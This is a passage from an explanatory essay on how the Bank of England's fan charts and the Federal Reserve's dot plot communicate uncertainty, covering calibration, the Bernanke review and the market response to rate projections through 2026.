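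The Bank of England economists did not accept that the committee should have drawn narrower inflation fans. They argued that a risk may have been real even if it never materialised. Inflation had been calm partly because people expected it to stay near the target, and those expectations could have shifted. The economists also pointed out that six years of forecasts are too few to separate skill from luck. The 22 two-year forecasts in their table cover only two or three separate two-year periods. A group that began publishing a year-ahead range for AI progress every quarter in 2027 would have to wait until 2033 for its first 22 outcomes, and would then have about as much evidence as Wallis had.

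A fan chart also gives probabilities for one date at a time, but people often want to know whether something will happen at any point over a longer period. In *Too Good to be True?*, Dowd used the Bank's model to estimate the probability that inflation would leave a plausible target range at some point up to early 2004. The probability was low or very low, which Dowd took as a reason to doubt the model. It can't be read off the chart because it depends on how strongly inflation in one quarter is tied to inflation in the next.

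### A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative

If inflation exceeds its target half the time, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of this every quarter is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts give no indication of which quarters are more likely to exceed the target. Galbraith and van Norden therefore also measured the resolution of the Bank's forecasts, meaning how well the forecasts separated quarters in which an event was likely from those in which it was not.

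Let $p$ be the forecast probability of an event, and let $x$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average squared error splits into three parts:

$$E(p-x)^2 = \operatorname{Var}(x) + E\big[p - E(x\mid p)\big]^2 - E\big[E(x\mid p) - E(x)\big]^2$$

The first part is the natural variability of the event, which no forecaster can change. The second is calibration error, and the third is resolution, which reduces the total. The forecaster who always announces 50% has no calibration error and no resolution, and scores 0.25. Another forecaster announces 80% in half the quarters and 20% in the rest, and the event happens at those rates. That forecaster also has no calibration error, but has a resolution of 0.09 and so gets a lower, better score of 0.16.

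Galbraith and van Norden applied this to the Bank's forecasts up to the second quarter of 2008, using the probabilities that inflation would stay at or below target and that GDP growth would fall below 2.5%. Unlike Wallis, they found strong evidence of miscalibration in the inflation forecasts at very short horizons, though the errors were small. These forecasts distinguished likely from unlikely cases up to about a year ahead. For GDP, the calibration errors were much larger and the forecasts had almost no resolution beyond one quarter, so the historical average would have been about as informative on whether growth would be weak in two years' time.

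### The outcomes outside the fan

Most of the evidence that the fans were too wide came from an unusually calm period. As the volatile years dropped out of the ten-year window, the inflation fan narrowed, and by 2005 it was little more than half as wide as in 1998. Its standard deviation nine quarters ahead was then 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for forecast errors since 1985.

Galbraith and van Norden report that in August 2009, after the financial crisis had hit, the Bank acknowledged that its forecasts from early 2008 had given no significant probability to what happened to inflation and growth over the next year. The Bank widened the GDP fan and skewed it downwards.

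The miss of 2021–22 was much larger. In early 2021 the Bank's central projection put inflation at about its 2% target in late 2022, but inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far outside the fan. Under the distribution worked through earlier, the top of the 90% fan is about 4.5%, and the chance of inflation of 11.1% or more is around one in a billion. The committee would have needed a $\sigma_2$ of about 5.5 points to put 11.1% just at the edge of a 90% fan with a mode of 2%, which would have made the top of the fan useless for planning in any ordinary year.

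Poor forecasting explains little of this. Bernanke compared the Bank's record since 2015 with those of six other central banks and found that it ranked in the middle. All of them did much worse after the pandemic began, as did private forecasters. Gas prices in Britain rose by 520% between the beginning of 2021 and August 2022, which markets had not expected either. But a fan is meant to show how wrong the central forecast could be, and one based on past errors can't allow for a kind of shock that didn't occur in the period those errors come from. The normal curve makes this worse, because it gives almost no probability to outcomes several standard deviations from the central forecast.

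### Forecasts built on the market's interest rates

The Bank takes government spending from official announcements and interest rates from market prices. If members think investors are wrong about rates, or that the government is about to change its plans, they publish a projection based on assumptions they don't expect to hold.

When the Bank projected inflation above 2% in two or three years' time, assuming the market's path for interest rates, investors used to infer that the committee thought the path too low. Bernanke writes that this inference was less reliable in the decade before the review, because larger shocks led the committee to publish forecasts in which inflation returned to target slowly anyway.

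The assumption mostly confused the press and the public. In February 2021 the Bank projected high unemployment because the government had not yet announced an extension of its furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic, although nearly everyone expected one. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession on the assumption that the government would do nothing about household energy bills. Three months later it forecast another long recession, largely because market prices implied higher interest rates than the committee probably expected. Anyone who read these forecasts as plain predictions would have been too pessimistic.

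The market path has technical faults too. Staff average prices over a three-week window that ends about a week before the meeting, so the figures are out of date by publication, and more so if the decision is a surprise. Investors' demand for compensation for risk also affects market rates. Even without this effect, prices would reflect the mean of investors' expectations, while the Bank's central projection is a mode.

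An outsider checking the forecast has to decide whether a miss came from the Bank's view of the economy or from the interest rates it assumed. Wallis argued in 2004 that the assumed rates hardly matter one year ahead, because inflation responds slowly to interest rates. Two years ahead, the committee's later decisions have had time to affect inflation, and nobody can say exactly by how much. The Bank's economists dealt with this in 2005 by testing the fan charts that assumed market rates, which they thought more plausible than constant rates.

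### Bernanke's case against the charts

The Bank's governing body commissioned the review in 2023, after inflation reached its highest level in four decades. Bernanke and a small team conducted about 60 interviews and observed the preparation of the November 2023 forecast. The review's eleventh recommendation was to eliminate the fan charts.

Bernanke accepted past forecast errors as a reasonable starting point. By 2024 the Bank was using errors since 2004, with less weight on 2020. He objected that the committee then adjusted the width and skew with, as far as he could tell, little or no basis in data, which gave the result a false precision. It also adjusted the fan for each variable separately, although a change in the risks to inflation ought to affect the fans for growth and unemployment. Adjusting them together properly would have taken hundreds of model runs per forecast. Bernanke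 recommended dropping the mean forecast as well, because staff calculated it from the width and skew.

Most of the journalists and market participants whom Bernanke's team interviewed thought the charts did a poor job of teaching people how uncertain forecasts are, so that was not a strong reason to keep them either. The media rarely printed the charts, and the public paid little attention to them. People concentrated on the central projection, as they had in 1995, before the Bank introduced the charts to stop this. The interviews don't show whether people who did look at a fan chart understood it, because the complaint was mostly that people never saw one.

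Bernanke wanted to replace the charts with a regular section on uncertainty, containing the Bank's record of past errors, a discussion of their causes, and a description of current risks in words. The Bank would also publish selected scenarios alongside its central forecast. These might show what would happen if energy prices rose sharply, or if workers' pay demands responded more strongly to inflation than the Bank believed. If a scenario also included the interest-rate response, readers could learn something about how the committee adjusts rates to economic conditions. Bernanke deferred the question of whether the committee should publish its own interest-rate forecast.

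Another answer to the complaint about ungrounded judgement was to base the judgement on data. In *Unknown measures*, a July 2023 post on Bank Underground, Bank staff describe a model that estimates the range of likely inflation from economic data. Higher inflation expectations raised the risk of very high inflation, and growing slack in the economy raised the risk of very low inflation. Bank staff also found that the risk of extreme outcomes can start to rise before inflation turns, which a fan based on average past errors would not show.

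### The defence of the fan

*The Bernanke Review*, by Aikman and Barwell, contains 28 responses from economists who follow the Bank. Several of the economists agreed with Bernanke about the charts' faults but not about the remedy.

Barwell, who works at an asset manager, argued that a central bank should set interest rates based on the mean rather than the single most likely outcome. Under Bernanke's plan, the committee would say that risks were on the upside but not by how much. In the worked example, an outsider would know that the mean was above 2.0% but not that it was 2.4%. Scenarios can't supply that figure, since a few examples of what might happen don't add up to an average. Barwell agreed that the mean is very hard to estimate, but thought the Bank should put more effort into it because doing so forces the committee to think about the right things.

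Charles Goodhart, a member of the first MPC, argued that Bernanke's own objection applies more strongly to scenarios. The number of possible scenarios is huge, and choosing among them is "even more ad hoc" than drawing a fan. Aikman, a former Bank economist, asked how anyone would hold the committee to account for its choice. After a few years, one can check fan charts by counting the outcomes that fell in each band, but it is not clear how one would check scenarios. If the Bank publishes one scenario with 2% inflation and another with 5%, and inflation turns out to be 3.5%, the Bank has been neither right nor wrong.

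Kate Barker, who sat on the committee from 2001 to 2010, helped decide to widen the fans during the financial crisis. She agreed that the existing charts had probably outlived their time. During her time on the committee, it never seemed the right moment to announce that members had become less uncertain. When the fans were very wide, less informed readers could take them as a sign that the Bank did not know what it was doing. But she thought a redesigned fan could still show how a known shock might play out. She expected scenarios to cause trouble too. If the Bank published one with a different government budget, people would ask whether it was recommending that budget or had inside information. If it dropped a scenario, they would ask why. She also doubted that anything would stop commentators from focusing on the central path.

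Others welcomed the scenarios, including Tomasz Wieladek, an economist at an investment firm, who thought they could be a very effective addition to the Bank's forecasts. Sushil Wadhwani doubted that the wider public would notice either way, because only a tiny fraction of people in Britain read what the Bank publishes. One economist who could not contribute told the editors that the form of the forecasts had not caused the inflation. In this economist's view, the committee had misjudged the economy and would have made the same decisions with fan charts, scenarios or anything else. That seems right about the decisions, but it doesn't address how well the public understood them.

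### What the Bank publishes now

The Bank of England (2024) responded on the day the review came out and committed to acting on all twelve recommendations. It conceded that fan charts had not communicated risk to the public effectively. But it said it would have to consider carefully whether scenarios could adequately replace the charts, and it set no date for dropping them. The version it decided to keep in 2025 is based on past forecast errors and no longer depends on the committee's guesses about width and skew. As a result, it can't show when the committee thinks inflation is more likely to be too high than too low, so the scenarios and the text have to show this.

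The Bank's *Monetary Policy Reports* in 2025 and 2026 have generally set out a baseline forecast together with scenarios. The Bank left the baseline out in April 2026 but had brought it back by November. Barker's prediction about the central path has therefore held up so far, at least for the Bank.

It is too early to say whether the new format forecasts risk any better, and researchers cannot check the calibration of scenarios that have no probabilities. The Bank could make the scenarios testable by attaching probabilities to them. If it gave a 25% chance of inflation above 4% in each of twenty well-separated forecasts, inflation should exceed 4% in about five of those cases. But members would have to agree on the 25%, and Bernanke's complaint about numbers with little basis in data would apply to it too.

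## What the Federal Reserve's dots show and leave out

The Federal Reserve's dot plot shows up to 19 officials' interest rate forecasts, with no spread around any of them. Readers can see how far the officials disagree, but not how sure each one is. A Bank of England fan chart shows a single forecast, agreed by a committee, with a spread around it.

### What an official submits

Four times a year, the members of the Federal Reserve's Board and the presidents of its regional banks write down what they think is most likely to happen to economic growth, unemployment and inflation over the next few years. Each also writes down an interest rate, which staff round to the nearest eighth of a percentage point and plot as a dot.

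Each official's forecast assumes that the committee will follow that official's own preferred policy, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains in its July report to Congress. An official who wants three rate rises forecasts inflation as if the committee will make them, even if no other official wants them. In June 2026 the median of 17 forecasts had inflation back at 2.0% in 2028, but those forecasts can each assume a different policy path, and the committee can follow only one.

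Officials' dots are separate from their votes. All 19 officials may submit a dot, but only 12 vote at any meeting. In July 2026 the voters chose nine to three to leave rates alone, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). A vote also settles only the current rate. In June the officials agreed unanimously to hold, while their dots for the end of the year were evenly split. The St. Louis Fed warns in The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, September 2025* (2025) that the projections are neither a committee plan nor a decision on future policy.

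An official's dot can mark a rate that they think has less than a 50% chance of being right. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, explained in June that officials had chosen outcomes they considered more likely than their other scenarios, but not necessarily more likely than not (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference*, 2026). Suppose an official sees a 35% chance that 3.875% will be the right rate at the end of the year, a 30% chance of 3.625%, a 20% chance of 4.125% and a 15% chance of 3.375%. The official puts the dot at 3.875%, despite seeing a 65% chance that another rate will turn out to be right.

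The Federal Reserve charts each variable separately, so outsiders can't match a dot to the forecast behind it. In June, officials' forecasts of inflation in 2026 ranged from 2.7% to 4.1%. One official might have chosen a rate of 4.125% because she expected 4% inflation, and another might have chosen the same rate because he expected 3% and thought even that was too high. If inflation then came in at 3%, she would probably drop her call for higher rates and he would keep his, because they have different reaction functions.

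For the same reason, the medians don't represent one official's outlook. The official with the median inflation forecast may be near the top on interest rates. A news story that pairs the two medians may describe a combination that no official had in mind.

### The dots of June 2026

When the committee met in June, its target for the federal funds rate was 3.50% to 3.75%, with a midpoint of 3.625%. investingLive (2026), a financial news site, counted the dots for the end of the year:

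| Midpoint of the target range | Change from June | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| 3.375% | One cut | 1 |
| 3.625% | None | 8 |
| 3.875% | One rise | 3 |
| 4.125% | Two rises | 5 |
| 4.375% | Three rises | 1 |

These counts fit the Federal Reserve's official figures. The full range is 3.4% to 4.4%, and the "central tendency", which leaves out the three highest and three lowest dots, is 3.6% to 4.1%.

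With 18 dots, the median is the average of the ninth and tenth lowest. These were 3.625% and 3.875%, so the median was 3.75%, which the Federal Reserve published as 3.8%. The most common value was 3.625%, and the mean was about 3.83%.

A median that falls in a gap between two groups is very sensitive to anyone who crosses the gap:

| Change to the June dots | Median | Published as |
|---|---|---|
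| None | 3.75% | 3.8% |
| One official moves from 3.625% to 3.875% | 3.875% | 3.9% |
| One official moves from 3.875% to 3.625% | 3.625% | 3.6% |
| Warsh adds a dot at 3.625% or lower | 3.625% | 3.6% |
| Warsh adds a dot at 3.875% or higher | 3.875% | 3.9% |
| The six highest dots all move up by a full point | 3.75% | 3.8% |

So a single official could have turned the headline median into a clear forecast of either no change or a rise. Warsh submitted nothing, which left it between the two. But six officials could have called for much higher rates without changing the median.

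Many reports treated the 3.8% as a decision to raise rates. The headline of MPA's *Fed projects one 2026 rate hike as Warsh skips dot plot submission* attributes the forecast to the whole Fed, although the article gives the even split correctly. The National (2026) reported that the "median official" was estimating a rate increase, but with 18 dots there was no median official. The investment firm PIMCO more carefully reported that nine of the 18 expected at least one rise. Warsh gave a better summary than the median when he told reporters at the press conference that half of his colleagues thought the rate should stay where it was or go lower by the end of the year, and half thought it should go higher.

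The reports were right that opinion had shifted. In March, all 19 officials had put the end-of-year rate within or below the existing target range, according to Fed Agenda's *Weekly Update*, and the median had been 3.4%. The two charts together showed that nine officials now favoured a rise, which none had favoured three months earlier. That information is useful, and it holds whether the median was 3.6%, 3.8% or 3.9%.

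### Officials can agree and still be unsure

The distance between the dots measures disagreement among officials and is a poor guide to uncertainty. The Federal Reserve says in its July report that officials' forecasts differ from one another by much less than forecasters' typical error over the past 20 years.

For interest rates, the gap grows with the horizon. The last column below adds and subtracts the average past error from the median, which should give a range with about a 70% chance of containing the outcome:

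| End of | Median dot | Lowest to highest dot | Average past error | 70% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.8% | 3.4% to 4.4% | ±0.7 | 3.1% to 4.5% |
| 2027 | 3.6% | 2.9% to 4.4% | ±1.8 | 1.8% to 5.4% |
| 2028 | 3.4% | 2.9% to 3.9% | ±2.3 | 1.1% to 5.7% |

The dots for 2028 sit closer together than the dots for 2027, although 2028 is harder to forecast. This is probably because officials expect the economy to have returned to normal by then and have similar ideas of what interest rate is normal. Someone who judged uncertainty by the scatter of the dots would conclude that the Federal Reserve was more confident about 2028 than 2027.

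A short calculation shows how little of the total uncertainty the dots reveal. Suppose official $i$ expects a rate of $m_i$ on average, with a standard deviation of $s_i$, and an outsider gives all $n$ officials equal weight. The variance of the outsider's combined forecast is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - \bar{m})^2$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the mean of the officials' forecasts. The sum on the left is the officials' average uncertainty, and the sum on the right is their disagreement. Treating each June dot as an average forecast, the disagreement comes to about 0.07, a standard deviation of 0.27 points. If each official was as unsure as past errors suggest, with a standard deviation of 0.7, then the average uncertainty was 0.49. Disagreement made up about an eighth of the total of 0.56. Had all the officials agreed completely, the standard deviation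 of the combined forecast would have fallen only from 0.75 to 0.70.

In September 2026 the committee raised its target range to 3.75–4%, according to the Federal Reserve's transcript of Warsh's opening statement that month. *Fed Delivers an October Surprise on Strategy, Not Politics* (Daly, 2026) reported that the committee left the range there in October. The midpoint is now 3.875%, and the highest of the 19 dots from March was at about 3.6%. Unless the committee cuts rates in December, the rate will end the year above all 19 dots. The June error range of 0.7 points, placed around the March median of 3.4%, would have reached 4.1% and included the actual rate.

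This does not mean the officials broke their word. Their median forecast for 2026 inflation rose from 2.7% in March to 3.6% in June, partly because of an energy shock, and officials who want to control inflation should respond to such a rise. But a household that had read the March dots as a promise of cheaper borrowing would still have felt let down.

The same distinction applies to a panel of AI forecasters. If twenty experts all estimate that AI is making research 1.5 times as fast, they may have excellent evidence, or they may be relying on the same weak study. A chart of their estimates would look the same in both cases.

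### The error bands

The Federal Reserve publishes a fan chart for the interest rate, using a method from David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip's 2017 paper, *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*. For the June 2026 chart, staff compared forecasts that private and government forecasters had published in the summers of 2006 to 2025 with what happened. For each forecast horizon, they squared the errors, averaged the squares and took the square root. Roughly 70% of outcomes should fall within that distance of the forecast if the errors follow a bell curve and future forecasts are about as accurate as past ones.

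Staff then draw the band symmetrically around the median dot, cutting it off at zero. The Federal Reserve admits that the band does not quite match the dots. The past errors are for average rates over the last three months of a year, and many come from forecasts of the yield on short-term government debt instead of the federal funds rate. The dots are for the last day of the year, and they record the rate officials think is appropriate, which is not always the rate they expect. Because the band is based on past errors, it gives a rough idea of how far the rate might end up from the median but can't show how unsure the current officials are.

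For growth, unemployment and inflation, the officials supply some of that information themselves. Each says whether uncertainty is higher than, lower than or similar to the average of the past 20 years, and whether the risks lean up or down. Staff turn the answers on uncertainty into an index by subtracting the number of "lower" answers from the number of "higher" ones and dividing by the number of officials. If 12 of 18 officials answered "higher" and three answered "lower", the index would be 0.5. The Federal Reserve publishes no such answers for the interest rate, although that forecast gets by far the most attention.

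Few people seem to notice the band. In December 2018 it came out three weeks after the dots, and in the July 2026 report it appears eleven pages after the dot plot. When Warsh read out the projections in June and September, he gave only medians, and none of the twelve reporters who questioned him in June asked about the range around them. This suggests that a warning on another page won't change the headline, but it is thin evidence about how people would treat a band printed on the dot plot itself, since the Federal Reserve has always kept the two charts apart.

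### Why the chair stopped submitting a dot

Warsh declined to submit projections in June and September. He told reporters that a dot was "not helpful in the conduct of policy". According to Fortune (2026), one of his objections is that the dot plot and other forward guidance hold the central bank to a predetermined course when it should be reacting to events.

Warsh also objects that the dots can make market prices less informative to the Federal Reserve. Market prices reflect the judgement of thousands of investors about where the economy is going, and Warsh called them probably the most important source of information for central bankers. But if investors base prices on the dots, officials who look at those prices see their own forecasts. An official who is wrong about inflation would find that investors seem to agree, and might become more confident for no good reason. Warsh wants investors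 to watch the economic data instead.

The argument is sound, but its importance depends on how closely investors follow the dots. The Chicago Fed's estimate that market expectations initially move by about a fifth of a surprise in the dots suggests that prices still reflect much independent judgement. Investors still read the other 18 dots despite the missing one. According to Bloomberg's *Fed’s Warsh Signals Revamp, But Offers Little Substance on Rates* (2026), markets "took to heart" the June projections. One reporter told Warsh that markets had taken the nine dots above the current rate as forward guidance.

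Warsh answered that his colleagues had filled in their forms with pencils, "those kinds with the big erasers", and did not feel bound by their dots six weeks or even six days later. In the terms of the theory, he was calling the dots Delphic. This is hard to reconcile with his fear that dots constrain officials. Perhaps officials do regard their dots as provisional at first, but find them harder to change once newspapers have printed them.

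Critics also complain about the forecasts' accuracy. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, argues that the Federal Reserve has forecast badly for a while and that Warsh is probably right to think the dot plot is more trouble than it is worth. The forecasts did miss in 2026, but Engstrom's comparison favoured the dots at many horizons, so people who stopped using them would not necessarily find anything better.

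### Keeping, changing or dropping the dots

Warsh's task force on communications is reviewing press conferences, minutes and transcripts as well as the dots. In June he expected it to finish by the end of the year. It can only make recommendations, and the committee will decide. He asked his colleagues to keep submitting projections in the meantime, and noted that some thought the current practice was acceptable.

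People who want to keep the dots mainly argue that the Federal Reserve should signal its moves to prevent misunderstandings (Newman 2026, *Jim Bianco on the Fed’s Forward Guidance*). PIMCO expected that less guidance could make short-term interest rates more volatile. Investors will try to guess the path of rates whether or not officials publish one, and without the dots they would have to piece it together from speeches. They would then probably give too much weight to the officials who talk most, whereas the dot plot counts each official once. It also records disagreement that a statement agreed by the whole committee tends to hide, and outsiders can check the dots afterwards.

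Joseph Tracy, a former Federal Reserve economist, has proposed blurring the dots to make it harder to mistake an official's best guess for a firm intention. Suppose that in June each dot had been a smudge reaching 0.7 percentage points either way. The smudge of an official at 3.625% would have run from about 2.9% to 4.3% and covered every other official's dot except the highest. The smudge of an official at 4.125% would have covered every dot except the lowest. The dots would have merged into one broad smudge, and the even split between holding and raising rates would have looked like the small difference of opinion it was.

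It is hard to decide how wide to make each smudge. If staff base the widths on past forecast errors, every official gets the same width, and the chart doesn't show who is less sure. If officials choose their own widths, they may have little basis for them, as Bernanke thought was true of the Bank of England committee's fan charts.

Under another proposal, which 金融界 reported in November, officials would forecast the rate twelve months ahead instead of at the end of the calendar year. Officials forecasting the rate for the end of 2026 are looking about nine months ahead in March, six in June and three in September. The dots tend to move closer together over the year because less can still happen, and readers may mistake this for growing agreement. A rolling forecast would always cover the same length of time, so readers could fairly compare its spread in March with its spread in September.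 But they could no longer follow the forecast for a fixed date as it changed, such as the median for the end of 2027, which rose from 3.1% in March to 3.6% in June and 4.1% in September.

The Federal Reserve could also link each official's dot to the same official's forecasts of inflation and unemployment, without giving names. Readers could then tell whether an official wants higher rates because she expects high inflation or because she is strict about inflation. This would come close to the explanation of officials' responses that Paulson asked for in November. But anonymity might not last, because there are only 19 officials and they give speeches all year. investingLive already attributed the lowest dot for 2026 in the March projections to Stephen Miran, then a member of the Board.

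Warsh has taken a step in Paulson's direction. In August he said officials must be confident that underlying inflation is moving towards 2% "clearly and at sufficient speed", and he repeated this standard for action when the committee raised rates in September. People can now see what the committee is looking at, and the committee is still free to change its mind. But Warsh put no numbers on "clearly" or "sufficient speed", so two investors could read the same inflation report and disagree about whether the standard had been met. When a reporter asked him in June to describe his reaction function, he warned that his answer would be very unsatisfactory, and then talked about credibility.

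The committee has also changed its calendar for 2027, when it will hold eight meetings but plans to decide on rates at only seven, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Moves Its Final Scheduled 2027 Rate Decision to November* (2026). The October meeting will deal with broad questions of strategy. Newman expects any changes from the task forces to follow in 2027.

The next dots are due at the meeting that ends on 9 December 2026. Officials who take part may not give speeches or interviews about policy between 28 November and 10 December (Cloud Y, 2026, *The Curious Case of the Vanished FOMC Blackout Schedule*), so investors have only the September dots to go on. Those dots showed that a majority of officials expected a higher target range by the end of the year. Schwab Asset Management's *Divided Fed Chooses Patience, Leaves Rates Unchanged* notes that another rise could come in December if their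 views have not changed. If the committee holds instead, some of those officials will have changed their minds or failed to persuade the others, and neither would break a promise.

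## How markets respond to published rate projections

In December 2024 the median dot implied half a percentage point of rate cuts in 2025. Forecasters had expected three-quarters of a point, according to MNI's *FED*, a note for traders. The projected rate for the end of 2025 was therefore about 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher than expected. Between 2015 and 2026, a surprise like this raised the market's own forecast by an average of about five basis points on the day. If traders took the dots as a promise, the forecast should have risen by the full 25.

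### Measuring a surprise

Prices already reflect what traders expect the dots to show, so only the unexpected part of a release can move prices. In an event study, economists isolate that part by subtracting what traders expected from what the Federal Reserve published, then see how far market rates moved in a short period around the release.

For expectations, the Chicago Fed's economists used a New York Fed survey that has asked financial firms since 2015 what they think the median dot will be for each year. Firms answer about nine days before the release. For the market's forecast of the policy rate, the economists used overnight index swaps, contracts whose prices reveal roughly what rate traders expect at a given date. They then estimated

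$$\Delta M_h = \alpha + \beta S_h + \gamma C_h + \varepsilon_h$$

Here $\Delta M_h$ is the change in the market's forecast for horizon $h$ on the day of the release, and $S_h$ is the surprise in the median dot for the same horizon. $C_h$ is how far the market's forecast had already moved in the nine days since the survey. The equation includes it because an inflation report published in that time could change both market rates and traders' expectations of the dots. The pass-through is $\beta$, which would be 1 if the dots were a promise that everyone believed.

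The economists had 43 dot plots to work with, from September 2015 to June 2026. These are their estimates of $\beta$, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Dots for the end of | Whole day | 30 minutes around the release |
|---|---|---|
| The current year | 0.19 (0.05) | 0.24 (0.03) |
| The next year | 0.34 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.05) |
| The year after that | 0.20 (0.08) | 0.13 (0.04) |
| Three years ahead | 0.10 (0.13) | not available |
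| All horizons together | 0.22 (0.04) | 0.20 (0.02) |

Even two standard errors higher, the whole-day estimate for all horizons would be only 0.30, so chance can't explain why it is below 1. The 30-minute window excludes the chair's press conference, which might otherwise have accounted for part of the response. It includes the committee's written statement, which is released with the dots. If high dots tend to come with a statement that also points to higher rates, the response to the dots alone is smaller than 0.2.

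A higher dot can mean that officials expect a stronger economy, or that they would set a higher rate in the same economy. To separate the two, the economists added the surprises in officials' growth and inflation forecasts, which they could measure from December 2017 with a Bloomberg survey. An inflation forecast one point higher than expected raised the market's rate forecast by 0.13 points, and a growth forecast one point higher raised it by 0.07. But the coefficient on the dots fell only from 0.23 to 0.20. If traders had used the dots only to learn about the economy, it should have fallen to about zero.

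Traders seem to learn something about the reaction function from the dots, which can show how a committee usually behaves without committing it to anything. They may also learn things about the economy that two median forecasts leave out, such as how worried officials are about unlikely but serious risks.

### The following months

The Chicago Fed's economists also followed the market's and the officials' forecasts after the day of the release, using a model in which each forecast can move towards the other every quarter. For a date one year away, the market closes about 27% of the gap in a quarter, and the officials close about 10%. For a date two years away, the figures are 13% and 9%.

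Suppose the dots for two years ahead are 25 basis points higher than expected and the market's forecast rises by five. In the model, the market's forecast catches up with the officials' over about two quarters. The officials' forecast rises slightly further, then falls. Both forecasts and the actual interest rate end up about 18 basis points above where they started.

If the estimate of 18 basis points is right, traders should have moved by that much on the day. The formula for the best response to a projection then implies, from a share of 18/25, or 0.72, that the projection's error variance is about 0.4 times the traders' own. Their actual response implies that it is four times their own. But the 90% range around the estimate is about 40 basis points wide by the end, so it would run from roughly zero to nearly 40. The first response of five basis points falls inside that range, so traders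 may have been right.

### Why traders move so little

D'Amico, King and Torralba, who carried out the Chicago Fed's study, think traders see the dots as highly uncertain conditional forecasts. An earlier paper supports this. *What does anticipated monetary policy do?* (D'Amico and King, 2023) uses surveys of expectations to estimate that over 70% of the signal about policy one year ahead is noise, with a higher share at longer horizons. If that is a share of the variance, traders should adjust their expectations by less than 0.3 points for each point of surprise in the signal, which is close to how they respond to the dots for the next year. On the same assumption, rates should end up less than 8 basis points higher after a 25-point surprise. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 18 basis points, although the range around that estimate is wide enough to include a figure that low.

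Traders might also distrust the officials, who have a motive to shade their projections because publishing them can influence the economy. *Optimal forward guidance in monetary policy* presents a model in which the public has a reason to follow projections only when it is most vulnerable to being misled. The paper also reports systematic differences, in American data, between the committee's projections and professional forecasts of inflation and growth. But a steady bias wouldn't produce a low pass-through. If traders knew that officials always published rates half a point too low, they would expect low dots and say so in the survey, and any remaining surprise would still be informative. Only a bias that traders can't predict would make them discount the surprise, and in these data such a bias would look the same as ordinary forecast error.

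Another possibility is that the economists measured the surprises badly. In June 2022 a *Wall Street Journal* article changed traders' expectations just before the meeting, after the surveys had closed. Anyone who relied on the surveys would have recorded a large surprise that traders had already partly absorbed. Errors like this pull the estimated pass-through towards zero. If the true surprises have variance $V$ and the measurement errors have variance $N$, then

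$$\beta_{\text{estimated}} = \beta_{\text{true}} \times \frac{V}{V+N}$$

For a true pass-through of 1 to produce an estimate of 0.2, the error variance $N$ would have to be four times $V$. With a typical measured surprise of 20 basis points, traders' expectations of the median dot would have to shift by about 18 basis points in nine days without this showing up in market rates, which is far too much. Correcting for a more plausible error variance, a third of $V$, would only raise the estimated pass-through from 0.2 to about 0.27.

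Slow learning fits the later months better than the other explanations. A trader who discounts a projection correctly moves to a new best guess at once, and is then as likely to revise it down as up. But the market's forecast keeps drifting towards the dots. Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam (2023) found that professional forecasters revise their view of the Federal Reserve's policy rule after seeing what the Fed does, which suggests that they don't fully know the rule beforehand. Traders may likewise wait for a few decisions before they believe what the dots showed about officials' behaviour. The drift is weak, though. The model explains only about 2% of the quarterly changes in the market's forecast, so nobody could have made much money trading on it.

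The Chicago Fed's economists found little sign that traders respond less to the dots when they are widely scattered. Disagreement among officials is only a small part of the uncertainty about future rates, so traders are probably right not to pay it much attention, and the finding doesn't show that they ignore uncertainty in general.

Much of the small first response is probably due to traders discounting the projections, and some of it to slow learning. Whatever the mix, traders as a group do not treat the projections as promises from the committee.

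### Old dots that linger

An inflation report can make the dots obsolete within weeks of their release. Engstrom tested whether private forecasters let go of them quickly enough. The dots are accurate enough when they come out that forecasters have good reason to use them. The trouble starts afterwards. Engstrom's regression has roughly this form:

$$r - F = a + b\,(F - D) + \text{controls} + e$$

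Here $r$ is the interest rate that eventually occurs, $F$ is the current private forecast, and $D$ is the median dot from the previous quarter. The left-hand side is the forecaster's error. If forecasters use all their information, the difference between their forecast and the old dots should not predict their errors, so $b$ should be zero.

Engstrom found that when forecasters had moved above the old dots, rates tended to come in higher still, and when they had moved below, lower still. Ahmad, Loa and colleagues (2026) write in their *Hutchins Roundup* summary of the paper that forecasters often moved in the right direction but not far enough.

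A little algebra shows what the size of $b$ means. Suppose the best available forecast is $E$, but the forecaster mixes in a share $k$ of the old dot, so that $F = (1-k)E + kD$. Then the expected error is

$$E - F = \frac{k}{1-k}\,(F - D)$$

and $b$ equals $k/(1-k)$. If the old dot is 3%, the best forecast is now 4% and $k$ is 0.2, the forecaster announces 3.8% and will on average be 0.2 points too low.

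In Engstrom's regressions for survey forecasts, the coefficient appears to rise from about 0.22 one quarter ahead (a $k$ of 18%) to 0.96 four quarters ahead (a $k$ of 49%). The dots may not cause all of the drag, because forecasters also tend to stick too closely to their own previous consensus, and did so before the dots existed. For market rates, the coefficients appear to be roughly half as large, and too imprecise to rule out zero. Engstrom describes the market result as weaker but still present after allowing for economic conditions and for the extra return investors want for taking risk.

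The clearest case of expectations being slow to move away from old projections is the winter of 2021–22. In December 2021 the median dot showed a fairly gradual rise in rates. Early in 2022, inflation data and officials' remarks pointed to a much faster rise, but surveys and market rates moved away from the December dots only slowly. Officials can encourage this reliance on old projections. At a press conference in early 2024, with no new projections to offer, the chair, Jerome Powell, referred reporters to the previous ones as "good evidence of where people are, although it is one cycle later".

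More frequent dots might help, but Engstrom warned that they could also add noise or give markets false confidence about future policy.

### Discounting new dots while clinging to old ones

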